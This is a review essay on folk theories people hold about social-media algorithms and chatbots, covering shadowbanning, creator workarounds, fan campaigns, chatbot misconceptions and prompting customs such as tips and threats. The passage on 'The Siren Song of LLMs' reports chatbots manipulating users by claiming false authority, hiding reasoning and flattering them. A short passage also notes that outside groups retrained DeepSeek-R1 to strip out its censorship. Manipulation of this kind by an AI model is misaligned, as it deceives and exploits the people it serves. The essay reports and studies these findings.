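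Believing that a platform has shadowbanned them affects users whether or not they are right. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* reports that many marginalized users who believed this felt frustrated and came to see the platform negatively. According to *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026), another study led by Mayworm, one of the Michigan researchers, linked users' theories about moderation to changing their vocabulary, posting less and leaving the platform.

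In 2019 Instagram apologized to pole dancers for wrongly demoting pole-dancing hashtags, which confirmed some of their suspicions. In 2023 it expanded Account Status, a page in the app's settings where users can check whether their posts or profile break its Recommendation Guidelines. These guidelines determine what Instagram shows to people who don't follow an account, and they are stricter than the rules for removing posts. Between May and July 2024, Are surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing content, asking them about Account Status (*'Sexy jail' and performative transparency*, 2026).

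Most respondents were glad at least to know that Instagram was limiting them, but 65% said the notices had not improved their experience. One wrote that being in the dark was bad, but that finding out their hypotheses had all been correct was no comfort. The notices don't show that all of these hypotheses were correct, because they confirm only that Instagram will not recommend a post to strangers. Respondents complained that the reasons Instagram gave were too vague to tell which movement, garment or word had caused the decision.

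Are, a pole dancer and researcher, recruited respondents through her own Instagram account and a clothing brand she represents. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so her survey is good evidence of what dancers believe and do, but not of how often Instagram penalizes pole dancing. Suspicion can also be common in groups that moderators don't particularly target. She cites research that found that many of the people who believe a platform has shadowbanned them are Republican men, although other research indicates that women and marginalized groups are affected more.

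### Revising a theory when the platform changes

A creator who finds a theory that works may not be able to rely on it for long. DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users in the United States for seven weeks in the summer of 2019, gave them a different task each week and then interviewed them. None was an influencer, but all had reason to care who saw their posts. All knew that the sites used algorithms, and all but three had noticed an algorithm change. They often mistook such changes for changes in the site's features, which are easier to see.

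DeVito sorted the participants by how detailed their theories were. "Functional" theorists knew an algorithm did something, such as choosing their posts, but named no mechanism. When the platform changed, they typically waited, tried small adjustments and sometimes gave up. "Structural" theorists named several factors the algorithm might weigh, and some ranked them. They gathered more information, experimented more and aimed their responses at the algorithm itself.

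Whether people adapted depended heavily on what DeVito calls platform spirit, a user's idea of what the platform is and what it is for. People saw adapting as work. They usually did it if a change fitted their idea of the platform, and otherwise tended to leave or post less. Several mentioned Tumblr's ban on adult content, which they felt had betrayed the site's purpose. A few structural theorists who were strongly attached to a platform stayed and fought back.

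One of these fighters ran an experiment with nine friends to find out whether Facebook's reaction buttons had different effects. They picked five other friends, five pages and five groups that they all followed. Three of the ten used only the "like" button on posts from these sources, three used only "love", three reacted as they normally would, and one didn't react at all. They charted how often the sources appeared in their feeds and concluded that "love" brought more posts. The comparison groups make this a far better test than most users attempt. But with at most three people in each group, differences in the data Facebook already had about each person could have produced the same result.

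DeVito found that structural theorists largely succeeded in adapting, but relied on participants' own accounts and deliberately did not separate real changes from imagined ones. A detailed theory may give people more things to try, and so a better chance of finding one that works, but it may also give them more ways to explain away a failure.

### Workarounds and the feedback that sustains them

Coded spelling, which users often call "algospeak", rests on the belief that software searches posts for forbidden words. The creator replaces a risky word with a misspelling or a substitute, such as "unalive" for "kill", posts the video and watches the view count. If the video does well, the code seems to have worked. If it does badly, the creator may decide that the filter now catches the code, and invent another. Both outcomes fit the belief, and creators who never post the plain word have nothing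 to compare the coded version with. The belief has some basis, because platforms do label posts automatically, and a simple list of banned words would miss a new spelling. However, a language model, which X uses for some of its labels, could probably identify the meaning from the context.

Women on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform for sharing posts and videos, have added misleading hashtags such as "Baby Supplemental Food" to their posts because they believed the system would then show them to fewer men. Zhou and Zhou describe research on this by Wan and colleagues, who analysed 5,800 posts and interviewed 24 users. The women had been harassed and found the platform's blocking and reporting tools inadequate. A woman who gets fewer hostile comments after adding the hashtag will naturally keep using it, though men may still see the post without commenting. As the hashtags became better known,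 the women had to change the tactic.

Creators schedule posts on the theory that early reactions decide how far a post spreads. They check when followers are online, publish just before that time and compare the results with earlier posts. Timing can matter, since X, for example, filters out posts that are too old. But creators who save their best work for the hour they think is best will get better results at that hour, and may never discover that the quality of the work was the reason. The theory can also go out of date. One of DeVito's participants realized that the time of a tweet no longer predicted who would see it, because Twitter had begun to put older tweets at the top of timelines under the label "In case you missed it".

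People delete, hide or repost content because they believe that a flagged post hurts the whole account, or that a second review may go better than the first. Instagram's rules partly support the first belief, since an account that posts material ineligible for recommendation can itself become ineligible. One of Are's respondents archived flagged posts, which hides them without deleting them, and restored them once Instagram had cleared the account. Instagram flagged a different post the next day, and this went on for over a month. Another respondent deleted flagged videos she could do without and rewrote her profile every other week to get it approved again. Some paid for a Meta Verified subscription hoping for better customer service, and felt cheated when staff only repeated that they had broken the guidelines.

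Respondents' efforts to lift the Instagram penalty reportedly failed, yet the one who archived posts said it was the only thing that had worked. Both can be true if Instagram clears an account for a while and then flags it again. A creator who acts during every penalty will have done something shortly before each one ends, so an action with no effect can become a superstition. It is just as hard to tell whether official appeals work. Respondents waited from less than a day to more than two weeks, often without an answer, and 72% said that the ability to appeal had not improved their experience.

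An engagement pod is a group of creators who agree to like and comment on one another's posts soon after publication. They believe that the ranking algorithm treats early reactions as a sign of quality and will then show the post to strangers. Members judge whether the pod works by counting likes, which is misleading because the count includes the pod's own. To measure the pod's effect, they would have to subtract those likes and compare the remainder with the likes on similar posts that the pod had left alone.

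Users "train" the feed by liking, searching for or lingering on what they want to see and skipping the rest. One of DeVito's participants believed that Facebook had begun to favour the friends people interact with most, so they looked up friends they rarely contacted and liked many of their old posts. This workaround has the firmest basis of those described here, because ranking models do learn from what people do. But users can easily misjudge whether it worked. When an old friend reappears in the feed, the likes may be the reason, or the friend may have started posting again.

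People seem to choose workarounds that match the cause they have in mind. Zhou and Zhou examined 262 comments from eight discussions on Xiaohongshu after the platform launched a World Cup channel in June 2026, which many users took as an attempt to attract men. In the 70 comments that contained both an explanation and a proposed response, users who blamed the algorithm mostly proposed technical measures, while those who blamed other people more often proposed enforcing the community's norms or teaching them to newcomers. The association was strong (Cramér's V = 0.583, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), but it doesn't show that the explanation came first. Someone who already knows how to adjust a feed may be quicker to blame the feed. The sample is also limited to discussions the researchers chose partly for their high activity.

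### How advice travels

Creators rarely work out these tactics alone. Bishop (2019) calls the theories that beauty vloggers share "algorithmic gossip". The word suits knowledge that people pass around because the official account is missing or unclear, and it doesn't imply that the knowledge is false. Delmonaco and colleagues (2024) use a more flattering term, "collaborative algorithm investigation", for users who pool their observations to define shadowbanning and try to prove it. Pooling can help because a weak post might explain a collapse in one creator's reach, but weak posts are unlikely to explain fifty such collapses on the same afternoon.

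Success also makes a creator sound like an authority. Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers and found that they pursued influence as if it were a game, with rules encoded in the algorithms. People listen to successful creators, although a large following may come from talent, luck or an early start, and creators who used the same tactics and failed have no audience to warn. Some successful creators also sell training, so they profit from seeming to know more than others.

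Organized fans of pop stars test and coordinate their theories more systematically. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 43 leading members of 12 Chinese fan clubs and interviewed 15 ordinary members. Two of the researchers joined in the fans' work and made suggestions that the leaders sometimes adopted. Taking part gave them unusual access to the leaders' discussions but made them somewhat less independent.

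The leaders first collect other fan groups' tutorials. They combine the parts that seem useful, have their own members try them, and watch whether comments and topics about their idol rise above those of rival groups. Then they revise and circulate the instructions, usually as an image. In one case an employee of Weibo, a Chinese social network, advised a leader to concentrate reactions on the post at the top of a topic. Her group tried this, the topic stayed on the trending list for about two hours, and she declared the new tutorial useful. Nobody had run the old tutorial on a comparable topic, so the result can't show that the new one was better.

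The same theory can lead to opposite instructions. One fan leader believed YouTube counts no more than three to five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. Chinese fans often replay a video more times than that, so their leaders advise them to watch without logging in. International fan organizations, whose members watch less often, tell those members to log in so that every view counts.

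People don't always abandon a theory when they see evidence against it. Fans of stars on the Chinese video site Bilibili had heard that a video needs 100,000 plays within 24 hours, along with enough likes and comments, to reach the trending list. But they saw some videos make the list with fewer plays and others miss it with more. One of their leaders admitted that they didn't know the mechanism and could only keep working blindly.

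The leaders make the work as easy as possible. One asks members to play videos in the morning, when they are at their work computers and can leave a video looping, because the phone app needs a tap every 20 minutes. Leaders also appeal to guilt by telling members that the idol has nobody else. One described how clubs consider this work when giving priority access to concert tickets. These rewards continue whether or not the algorithm responds, so the fans' persistence is little evidence of whether a tutorial is right. Xiao and colleagues found that improvements are often visible only to the leaders, and that some ordinary members doubted their efforts made any difference.

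Changes made by the platforms are better evidence that fans have some effect. Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list in December 2020 after fans repeatedly pushed their idols onto the main one. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays towards its rankings. Companies have little reason to redesign a ranking to stop something that doesn't work. These changes support the general theory that mass activity moves the rankings, but they don't confirm the details of any tutorial.

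### Pushing posts into other people's feeds

Some users coordinate to help strangers by deliberately reacting to posts they think the algorithm suppresses, so that others will see them. Karizat and colleagues documented this tactic on TikTok, and Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) take it up in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had reacted to something, or avoided reacting, to influence other people's feeds.

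Fedorova and colleagues analyse the tactic with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Their model starts from a table of users' true preferences, with one row per user and one column per item. Users' clicks may not match these preferences. The recommender cannot learn the whole table of clicks, so it keeps only the strongest patterns and gives each user the item that looks best in the simplified table. A pattern's strength is its singular value, a number that grows as more people share the pattern and as their ratings rise. The model represents the recommender's limit as a threshold, and the recommender loses any pattern whose singular value falls below it.

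Suppose ten users rate book A at 1 and book B at 0, while two users rate A at 0 and B at 1. The two patterns have strengths of √10 ≈ 3.16 and √2 ≈ 1.41. If the recommender's threshold is 1.6, it drops the weaker pattern, and in the model the two minority users receive popular items instead. Now suppose five of the ten majority users pretend to like B by an amount η.

| Pretended rating of B (η) | Strength of the weaker pattern | Result |
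|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | The recommender misses the minority's taste |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | Still below the threshold |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | Everyone gets the book they prefer |
| 1.2 | 1.89 | The five helpers get B, although they prefer A |

The helpers must therefore exaggerate enough to make the pattern visible, but not so much that the recommender classifies them as members of the minority. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this strategy can work under certain conditions, chiefly that the two groups' tastes differ enough. They also prove that it can benefit a platform that wants to maximize engagement, because the helpers click more than they otherwise would, so an intended protest may raise the company's revenue.

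The model also applies to the theory that feeds strain out marginalized people. In the example, the people who like book B lose out because they are few and the recommender has too little data about them, although nobody has penalized them or the book. Users who infer a deliberate penalty from such a pattern would mistake the cause of a real disadvantage, but their workaround could still help.

Whether real groups can do this is less certain. Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books using data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They then altered the data to simulate a campaign for ten little-known books and their authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who would like those books, and overall accuracy hardly suffered. But in the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books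 took part. The fan leaders in China estimated that only 3% to 5% of a club's followers take part in complicated tasks, and about 10% in simple daily ones. Users would also have to agree on how much to exaggerate without knowing the platform's threshold.

### Denials and what they do to users' confidence

In 2018 Instagram said that shadowbanning was not real and that it did not hide posts for using too many hashtags. Its head, Adam Mosseri, later also said that shadowbanning was "not a thing" and that nobody was guaranteed a place on Explore, the page where Instagram recommends posts from strangers. Cotter's 2021 article *Shadowbanning is not a thing* takes its title from his phrase and draws on interviews with 17 influencers and on their online discussions.

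Cotter argues that Instagram's denials of shadowbanning can amount to "black box gaslighting". People assume that a company knows its own algorithm, so the company can make users doubt what they have learned and can discredit sound criticism. An influencer may see that a post has reached nobody through its hashtags, but the company, which alone holds the data, replies that shadowbanning doesn't exist. Influencers who stand by what they saw risk looking ignorant, and those who make a living from giving advice have the most to lose. One influencer who worked in social media marketing had suspected that Instagram punished people for reusing the same hashtags, but she stopped believing in shadowbanning after the denial. Others concluded that Instagram was lying and trusted one another more.

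Instagram and the influencers may have been using the word "shadowban" differently. Gillespie explains that on early message boards, a shadowban hid everything a person posted from everyone else while the site looked normal to that person. Platforms now use milder measures, such as recommending a post less often or only to followers. A company that does this can truthfully deny shadowbanning in the old sense, even when influencers are correctly reporting it in their broader sense of any unannounced loss of reach. Gillespie accepts this distinction but agrees with Cotter about its consequences, because the ambiguity lets a platform deny "shadowbanning" while admitting elsewhere that it reduces the reach of posts.

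The reply explains how the dispute arose better than it defends the denials. Instagram could have acknowledged that it limited some posts and explained which kinds. Even so, Cotter's argument applies better to users' observations than to their explanations. Creators can use Instagram's statistics to check, at least roughly, whether their hashtags bring in viewers, but the claim that Instagram punishes people for repeating hashtags is a guess about the cause, and the company may be right to reject it. Denying the guess does harm when it leads people to distrust the observation as well. Cotter acknowledges that platforms' knowledge is also partial, since engineers who know the code may not know how it has affected a particular group of users.

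In *Platform gaslighting* (2025), Divon and colleagues extend the argument from public statements to individual complaints. They contend that platforms evade accountability when their staff and automated systems dismiss what creators say has happened to them. According to the University of Michigan, Mayworm recommends that platforms explain why they suppress certain categories of content and validate users' experiences instead of denying them. A platform can do that without endorsing every theory. During the January 2026 outage, TikTok could truthfully confirm that views had disappeared, but if the outage was the cause, it could not truthfully confirm that it had suppressed political videos. Creators could not check the company's explanation from their own view counts. Checking it requires a systematic comparison of what different accounts can see. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of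 Political Content on TikTok* (2026), Ibrahim sets out what a credible comparison requires.

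## What chatbot users believe and how they word their prompts

Chatbot users can experiment more easily than creators because they don't have to wait for an audience. They can ask a question, read the answer within seconds, change a word and ask again. But the answer depends partly on chance and on text the user cannot see, so quick experiments do not necessarily lead to accurate theories.

### Where the theories come from

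*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyses focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Participants' theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it produces answers, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. They built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them with familiar objects.

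Users can form mistaken beliefs about chatbots from terminology, experience or analogy. Someone who takes "machine learning" literally may suppose that a chatbot learns from each conversation, although the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed while people use it. Someone who asks a question only once may not realize that the chatbot could have given many other answers. Someone who compares a chatbot with a search engine may assume that every answer it gives already exists somewhere.

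Li and colleagues found that people's theories shaped their strategies. For example, a person who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine has reason to type keywords, while someone who thinks of it as an assistant has reason to explain the task. Members of a focus group can pick up theories from one another, so the method is better at showing how people reason about chatbots than at showing what each of them believed beforehand.

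Many people believe that chatbots retrieve stored answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the full data from a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Asked what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question, 45% said that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses. The database theory is partly right about products that search the web first, but even those usually write a new text from what they find. People who expect a stored answer have little reason to suspect that a chatbot has invented a reference.

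In a survey of 568 undergraduates, *GenAI-101* found that students often overestimated chatbots' abilities, but that those who knew more about how chatbots work judged these abilities more accurately. The survey doesn't show that the knowledge improved their judgement, since careful students may both know more and judge better.

Some people form theories about chatbots without trying them. Knor (2025), in *Error Imaginations*, held two focus groups with 24 German university students about using chatbots for political information. Most had never done so, but they had vivid ideas about the errors they would meet. They stayed away because they feared that a chatbot would manipulate them without their noticing. They attributed errors to unavoidable technical limits or to users' mistakes, and Knor thinks these explanations take the blame off companies. Knor points out that people who avoid a chatbot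 never get the experience that could correct their theories. But using one would correct them only if the students recognized its errors, and a believable false answer about politics is hard to spot.

### Where users think their data goes

Theories about chatbots also affect what people are willing to tell them. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to begin booking a New York hotel with two chatbots, using invented personal details. Google's Gemini used the company's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew diagrams of where they thought their data had gone. The researchers found four mental models.

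| Mental model | Where the data goes | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot runs the booking and exchanges data with its parent company, which people trust separately | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot only passes data to the parent company, which deals with the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and the parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
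| Agent | The chatbot deals directly with the hotel service, and the parent company plays no part | 9 | 21 |

Twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. This surprised the researchers, because people usually worry less when one company provides the whole service. They suggest that Expedia's logo showed participants that a familiar business was taking over, whereas Google's services blended into one another.

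The mental models cannot explain the whole difference in privacy concerns. Nine people held the agent model for both chatbots, yet eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Gemini also appeared to complete the reservation itself, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia for the last step, a difference that matters for privacy. Six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because it had not asked them for sensitive information.

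A mental model also doesn't determine what a person will disclose. Two participants equated Gemini with Google and judged it by the company's reputation, but they disagreed about that reputation. One would not give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while the other was fairly relaxed about doing so because she already knew the company.

Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. The agent model has the most serious gap because it leaves out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. A user who thinks this way might read Expedia's privacy policy and never look for OpenAI's.

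### Six misconceptions and what is true in them

Lin examines six folk theories of language models that recur in journalism, research and everyday talk. Each contains some truth but blurs at least one of four distinctions:

- the goal a company trains a model on, as against what the finished product can do
- the whole range of answers a model could give, as against the answers people get under particular settings
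- three kinds of memory: what training has left in the weights, the text of the current conversation, and the records that a product stores separately
- competence at a task, as against agency, which involves having beliefs and intentions.

| Misconception | What is true | What it blurs | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | They learn by predicting the next token | Training goal and finished product | Dismissing what a system can do, especially with tools |
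| They give the average of the internet | Training fits patterns in a vast amount of text | Possible answers and observed answers | Treating bland output as inevitable, when it often results from a company's choices |
| They just memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | The three kinds of memory | Treating all output as copied, and overlooking where memorization is a real risk |
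| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store information elsewhere | The three kinds of memory | Trusting a chatbot to learn from chats, or assuming that nothing carries over |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters outside them | Assuming that a company can undo the training without side effects |
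| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Crediting them with beliefs and rights, or dismissing real abilities |

In discussing the autocomplete theory, Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT still predicted one token at a time, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and the results went into its next prompt. It would therefore be wrong to infer from "it only predicts words" that GeneGPT could not look up a gene.

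The way people work with a model also matters, in ways that a theory about what the model "really is" would not have predicted. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. When researchers changed the procedure so that doctor and model first assessed each case separately and the model then compared their assessments, doctors scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

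The belief that a chatbot "learns from my chats" is false of the model the user is talking to, but may be true of a later one. If a user mentions an illness, the model's weights don't change at that moment, but the chatbot can use the information for as long as it remains in the conversation's text. The product may also save it in a profile and add it to a prompt weeks later, and the company may keep a log and train a future model on it.

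Lin's case against the filter theory is less clear-cut. Companies fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples or on people's ratings of its answers, which changes the same weights that hold its knowledge. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its political censorship lies partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Outside groups retrained or edited the weights so that the model answered political questions, and reported that its other abilities largely survived. This supports Lin's point that the censorship was more than a separate layer on top of the model, but it also suggests that people who call such training "removable" are nearly right. The idea of a neutral core is harder to defend, because the original training text already reflects the values and omissions of the people who wrote it.

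Only Lin's diagnosis of the last misconception depends on the premise that current models lack consciousness, unified beliefs and human-like understanding, which Lin treats as settled. A reader who considers these questions open can still accept the practical advice to ask what tasks a system performs reliably instead of judging its mind by its fluency.

### When folk theories enter the rules

Experts' folk theories can end up in the rules they write about AI. Lin compared the six misconceptions with policies in place in April 2026 at the academic publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science and the American Psychological Association, and found wording that reflects all but the filter theory.

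In a document meant to regulate authors, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science make a sweeping claim about minds, describing language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The claim is hard to reconcile with evidence that Lin presents elsewhere. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a program scores them, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most of them and improved on several. Lin would have policy writers name the tasks they are concerned about and ask how reliably a given system performs those tasks.

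A second example is confidentiality. The American Psychological Association warns that the organization running a generative AI tool will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that this treats all such tools alike, though they differ in what they store and who can see it. A reviewer who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to send the manuscript to any company, but a rule based on the general warning could forbid this harmless use.

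Some of Lin's other readings are harsh. The Association for Psychological Science says that language models "can" produce text that sounds right but is scientifically implausible. That is true, so saying it is poor evidence that the association thinks of models as mere autocomplete. The warning about confidentiality is sensible advice for someone who doesn't know how their chatbot stores data.

The confused wording may not have mattered much so far, because the policies themselves have had little effect. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted rules on AI, mostly requiring disclosure. Authors rarely disclosed using AI, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one. A folk theory written into a rule would matter more if the rule were enforced, since even people who knew the theory was wrong would have to comply.

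### Minds, manipulation and blame

Some users make the opposite mistake to the publishers, whose wording denies chatbots a human ability. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called Day that kept a detailed psychological profile of each user. Six of the 22 participants saw its impressive memory as a form of agency. In Lin's terms, they took a product's stored records as a sign of a mind.

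Such beliefs could affect whom people hold to account. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot claimed authority it did not have, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it concealed how it had reached its answer, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six blamed the user for falling for excessive flattery.

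The same group judged all the conversations, so blame evidently depended on the kind of manipulation as well as on people's general theories of chatbots. Also, blaming the model does not always mean attributing a mind to it. One participant said the model itself might be biased, as one might say of a faulty set of scales.

Shi and colleagues argue that people who see intentions in a chatbot may lower their guard as they would with a friend, while people who deny it any mind may overlook manipulation. One participant did regard a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" that could not be deceptive. But the researchers did not measure beliefs about minds separately, and seeing an intention can also make people more wary. Of 310 cases in which participants recognized the manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply in only 57 (18.4%). Some of those who preferred it enjoyed the praise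 or found the product links convenient.

Whom users blame matters for oversight because it affects what they do next. Users who blame the company can complain to it or to a regulator. Those who blame the model may only reword the prompt or stop using the model, and those who blame themselves may tell nobody. Legal rulings can assign responsibility more firmly than users do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false information and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

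Many people reject the idea that a machine can be responsible for what it does, though for different reasons. When *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked participants to explain their views, 39% said that chatbots are only programmed code, 31% pointed to the developers and users who control them, and 30% said that chatbots lack consciousness. Only the participants who pointed to developers and users identified anyone who could correct a fault.

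According to Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, users who assume that a chatbot has mental states are more likely to rely on it too much or become emotionally dependent on it. Their experiment cannot confirm this for people because language models played the users. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) suggests that such beliefs may last because people who find comfort in a chatbot's company have a motive to think that somebody is there. It adds that they may not need the belief to get the comfort, and that a chatbot's endless patience may lead them to expect the same of humans.

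### Prompts as folklore

People also reveal their theories in what they write to chatbots. In October 2024 an X user called eigenrobot published their custom instructions for ChatGPT, a standing text that it applies to every conversation. Other users bookmarked the post about 7,700 times, adapted the text and recommended it to one another as "the eigenprompt". Gunderson (2025), in *Don't Worry About Formalities*, calls such prompts "algorithmic folklore", creative practices that people develop together around automated systems.

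The eigenprompt asks for slang, sarcasm and disagreement instead of servile politeness. Anyone who tries it can see whether the tone changes, and some X users recognized its style in other people's screenshots. Other instructions rely on guesses about how the model works. One tells the model to respond dismissively to irritating requests, which Gunderson takes as a sign that the prompt's users assume the model has feelings. Another tells it to reply "!!!!" if a policy prevents a straight answer. This presupposes that the model has a straight answer ready and can report what is holding it back, as in the theory that a filter sits on top of a neutral core. People who bookmarked the prompt may not share these assumptions, since many may only have wanted a less obsequious chatbot.

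Other prompting customs consist of a single phrase or move. For each one, the table lists a belief that would justify it and a reason that belief might appeal to someone who knows a little about language models. These beliefs are inferences from the customs, and people may copy a phrase without any theory of how it would work.

| What users do | Belief that would justify it | Why it might seem reasonable |
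|---|---|---|
| Add a "magic" phrase, such as "let us reason step by step" | The right words switch on a better way of working | Every word of the prompt can affect the prediction of the answer |
| Offer a payment | The chatbot saves its best effort for those who reward it | It learned from text by people, who often work harder for money |
| Threaten it with punishment | It wants to avoid harm | In human writing, high stakes often go with careful replies |
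| Say "please" and "thank you" | Courtesy earns better help, or may count in the user's favour one day | Polite questions may have drawn better answers in the training text |
| Give it a role, such as an expert | It has knowledge that it uses only in character | Words about experts may make expert-sounding text more likely |
| Restart the chat | It has become confused or stubborn and needs a fresh start | A new chat leaves out the earlier messages |

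Restarting the chat has the firmest basis in how the products work, because it removes the earlier conversation from the prompt, although a product that stores details about the user may bring some of them back. People with quite different theories may use the same words when they offer a chatbot payment or threaten it. One person may offer a tip because they imagine that the chatbot wants money, and another because they think that mentioning money will steer the prediction towards more thorough text. Readers cannot tell from the prompt alone which theory its writer holds. Controlled tests are needed to find out whether any of these phrases improves the answers.

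Critics of a prompting custom may also rely on folk theories. The programming blog post *Prompting 101* (2026) calls it a common mistake to begin a prompt by giving the model a role, such as a software architect with 40 years of experience at Google, Meta and NASA. It recommends showing the model what to do instead of telling it how to behave. It argues, among other things, that telling an underperforming employee they are an overperformer would not work either. The advice may be good, but this argument relies on the same comparison between chatbots and people that makes it seem sensible to threaten a chatbot or offer it a tip.

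### From instructions to hints

Chatbot users' requests have become less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among requests to perform a task, the share that named the action, as in "summarize this article", fell from 62.9% (416 of 661) to 48.0% (324 of 675). The rest left the action implied, for instance by pasting in some code without comment.

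Other features changed in the same direction. Among indirect requests, the share phrased as a question, such as "Can you translate this?", halved from 24.8% to 12.4%. The combined share of fragments, such as "to English", and pasted material with no instruction rose from 23.8% to 40.0%.

Longer conversations explain very little of the fall in the share of requests that name an action. Follow-up messages such as "Try again" name an action less often than opening prompts do, and they made up more of the requests in 2025. But if follow-ups had stayed at their 2023 share, about 48.9% of requests in 2025 would have named an action, instead of 48.0%. Among opening prompts alone, the share that named an action fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

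Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have revised their idea of ChatGPT and now expect it to work out what they want. This is plausible, but habit could produce the same prompts. A user may once have left out the word "translate", received a translation anyway, and kept leaving it out without any view about why that worked. The two explanations predict different behaviour when an incomplete prompt is likely to fail. Someone with a theory of what ChatGPT can infer would spell out the task when the context gives few clues or when using a weaker chatbot, while someone acting from habit would still leave it out.

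The prompts cannot settle the question because the study did not follow individuals. ChatGPT gained many users between the two years, and the newcomers may have written tersely from the start, perhaps because they were used to search engines. People may also have changed which conversations they choose to share. As with Kempton's thermostat records, behaviour is weak evidence of belief. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time, give them ambiguous tasks and ask what they expected the chatbot to do.

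A preliminary sample from Reddit communities that discuss prompting showed the opposite pattern. Enthusiasts tend to write long, explicit prompts with roles, formats and worked examples. They may believe more strongly that wording matters, or they may have harder tasks.

The share of requests and questions that were polite also fell, from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. Šekrst and Karlić take this as a sign that users treat ChatGPT more as an instrument than as a social partner, although people also drop "please" with colleagues they know well. In a YouGov survey, 35% of respondents said they always or often used phrases like "please" and "thank you" with AI assistants, and 26% said they never did. These results are compatible with the study's because the survey counted people and included voice assistants such as Alexa, while the study counted messages. Respondents may also overestimate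 how polite they are.

### Asking again until the answer fits

Fortune-telling shows how easily repeated trials can strengthen a belief without testing it. For *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues examined 1,045 posts on Xiaohongshu and Weibo and interviewed 20 users. People frequently told the chatbot to act as a master fortune-teller, gave their date of birth and asked about love, work or exams. About 61% of the posts were positive, often praising the accuracy of a prediction, and only 6% were negative.

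The researchers explain this partly by confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief, and partly by the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. Some users ask for the same reading several times or compare several chatbots, but this is a weak test because each extra reading is another chance for one to seem to fit. If each reading has a 30% chance of seeming to fit a person's life, the chance that at least one of five independent readings will seem to fit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A user who remembers the readings that fitted and forgets the rest will think the chatbot is accurate.

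To test the readings properly, a user would have to decide beforehand what would count as a miss and then count the misses. Few have much reason to do this. The people interviewed wanted emotional support more than accurate predictions, and the readings rarely changed their beliefs or decisions. According to *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026), many users know that a computation produces the reading and still find emotional meaning in it.

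## Controlled tests of prompting tricks and how superstitions form

A user who offers a chatbot a tip and gets a good answer cannot tell what the answer would have been without the offer. Researchers can estimate this by putting the same question to the same model many times, with and without the offer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) did this for eight tips, threats and emotional appeals in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. The team, from the Wharton School, was checking a prominent claim by Google co-founder Sergey Brin that models tend to do better if people threaten them.

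### Tips, threats and a sick mother

Two of the prompts promised a tip, one of a thousand dollars and one of a trillion. Three threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR if it got the question wrong. One said the question was very important to the user's career. Another was an invented e-mail warning that a single mistake in 100 attempts would get the model shut down. The longest told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that someone had killed its predecessor for not checking its work, and that Wharton would pay it a billion dollars for a good job. A ninth version added nothing and served as the baseline.

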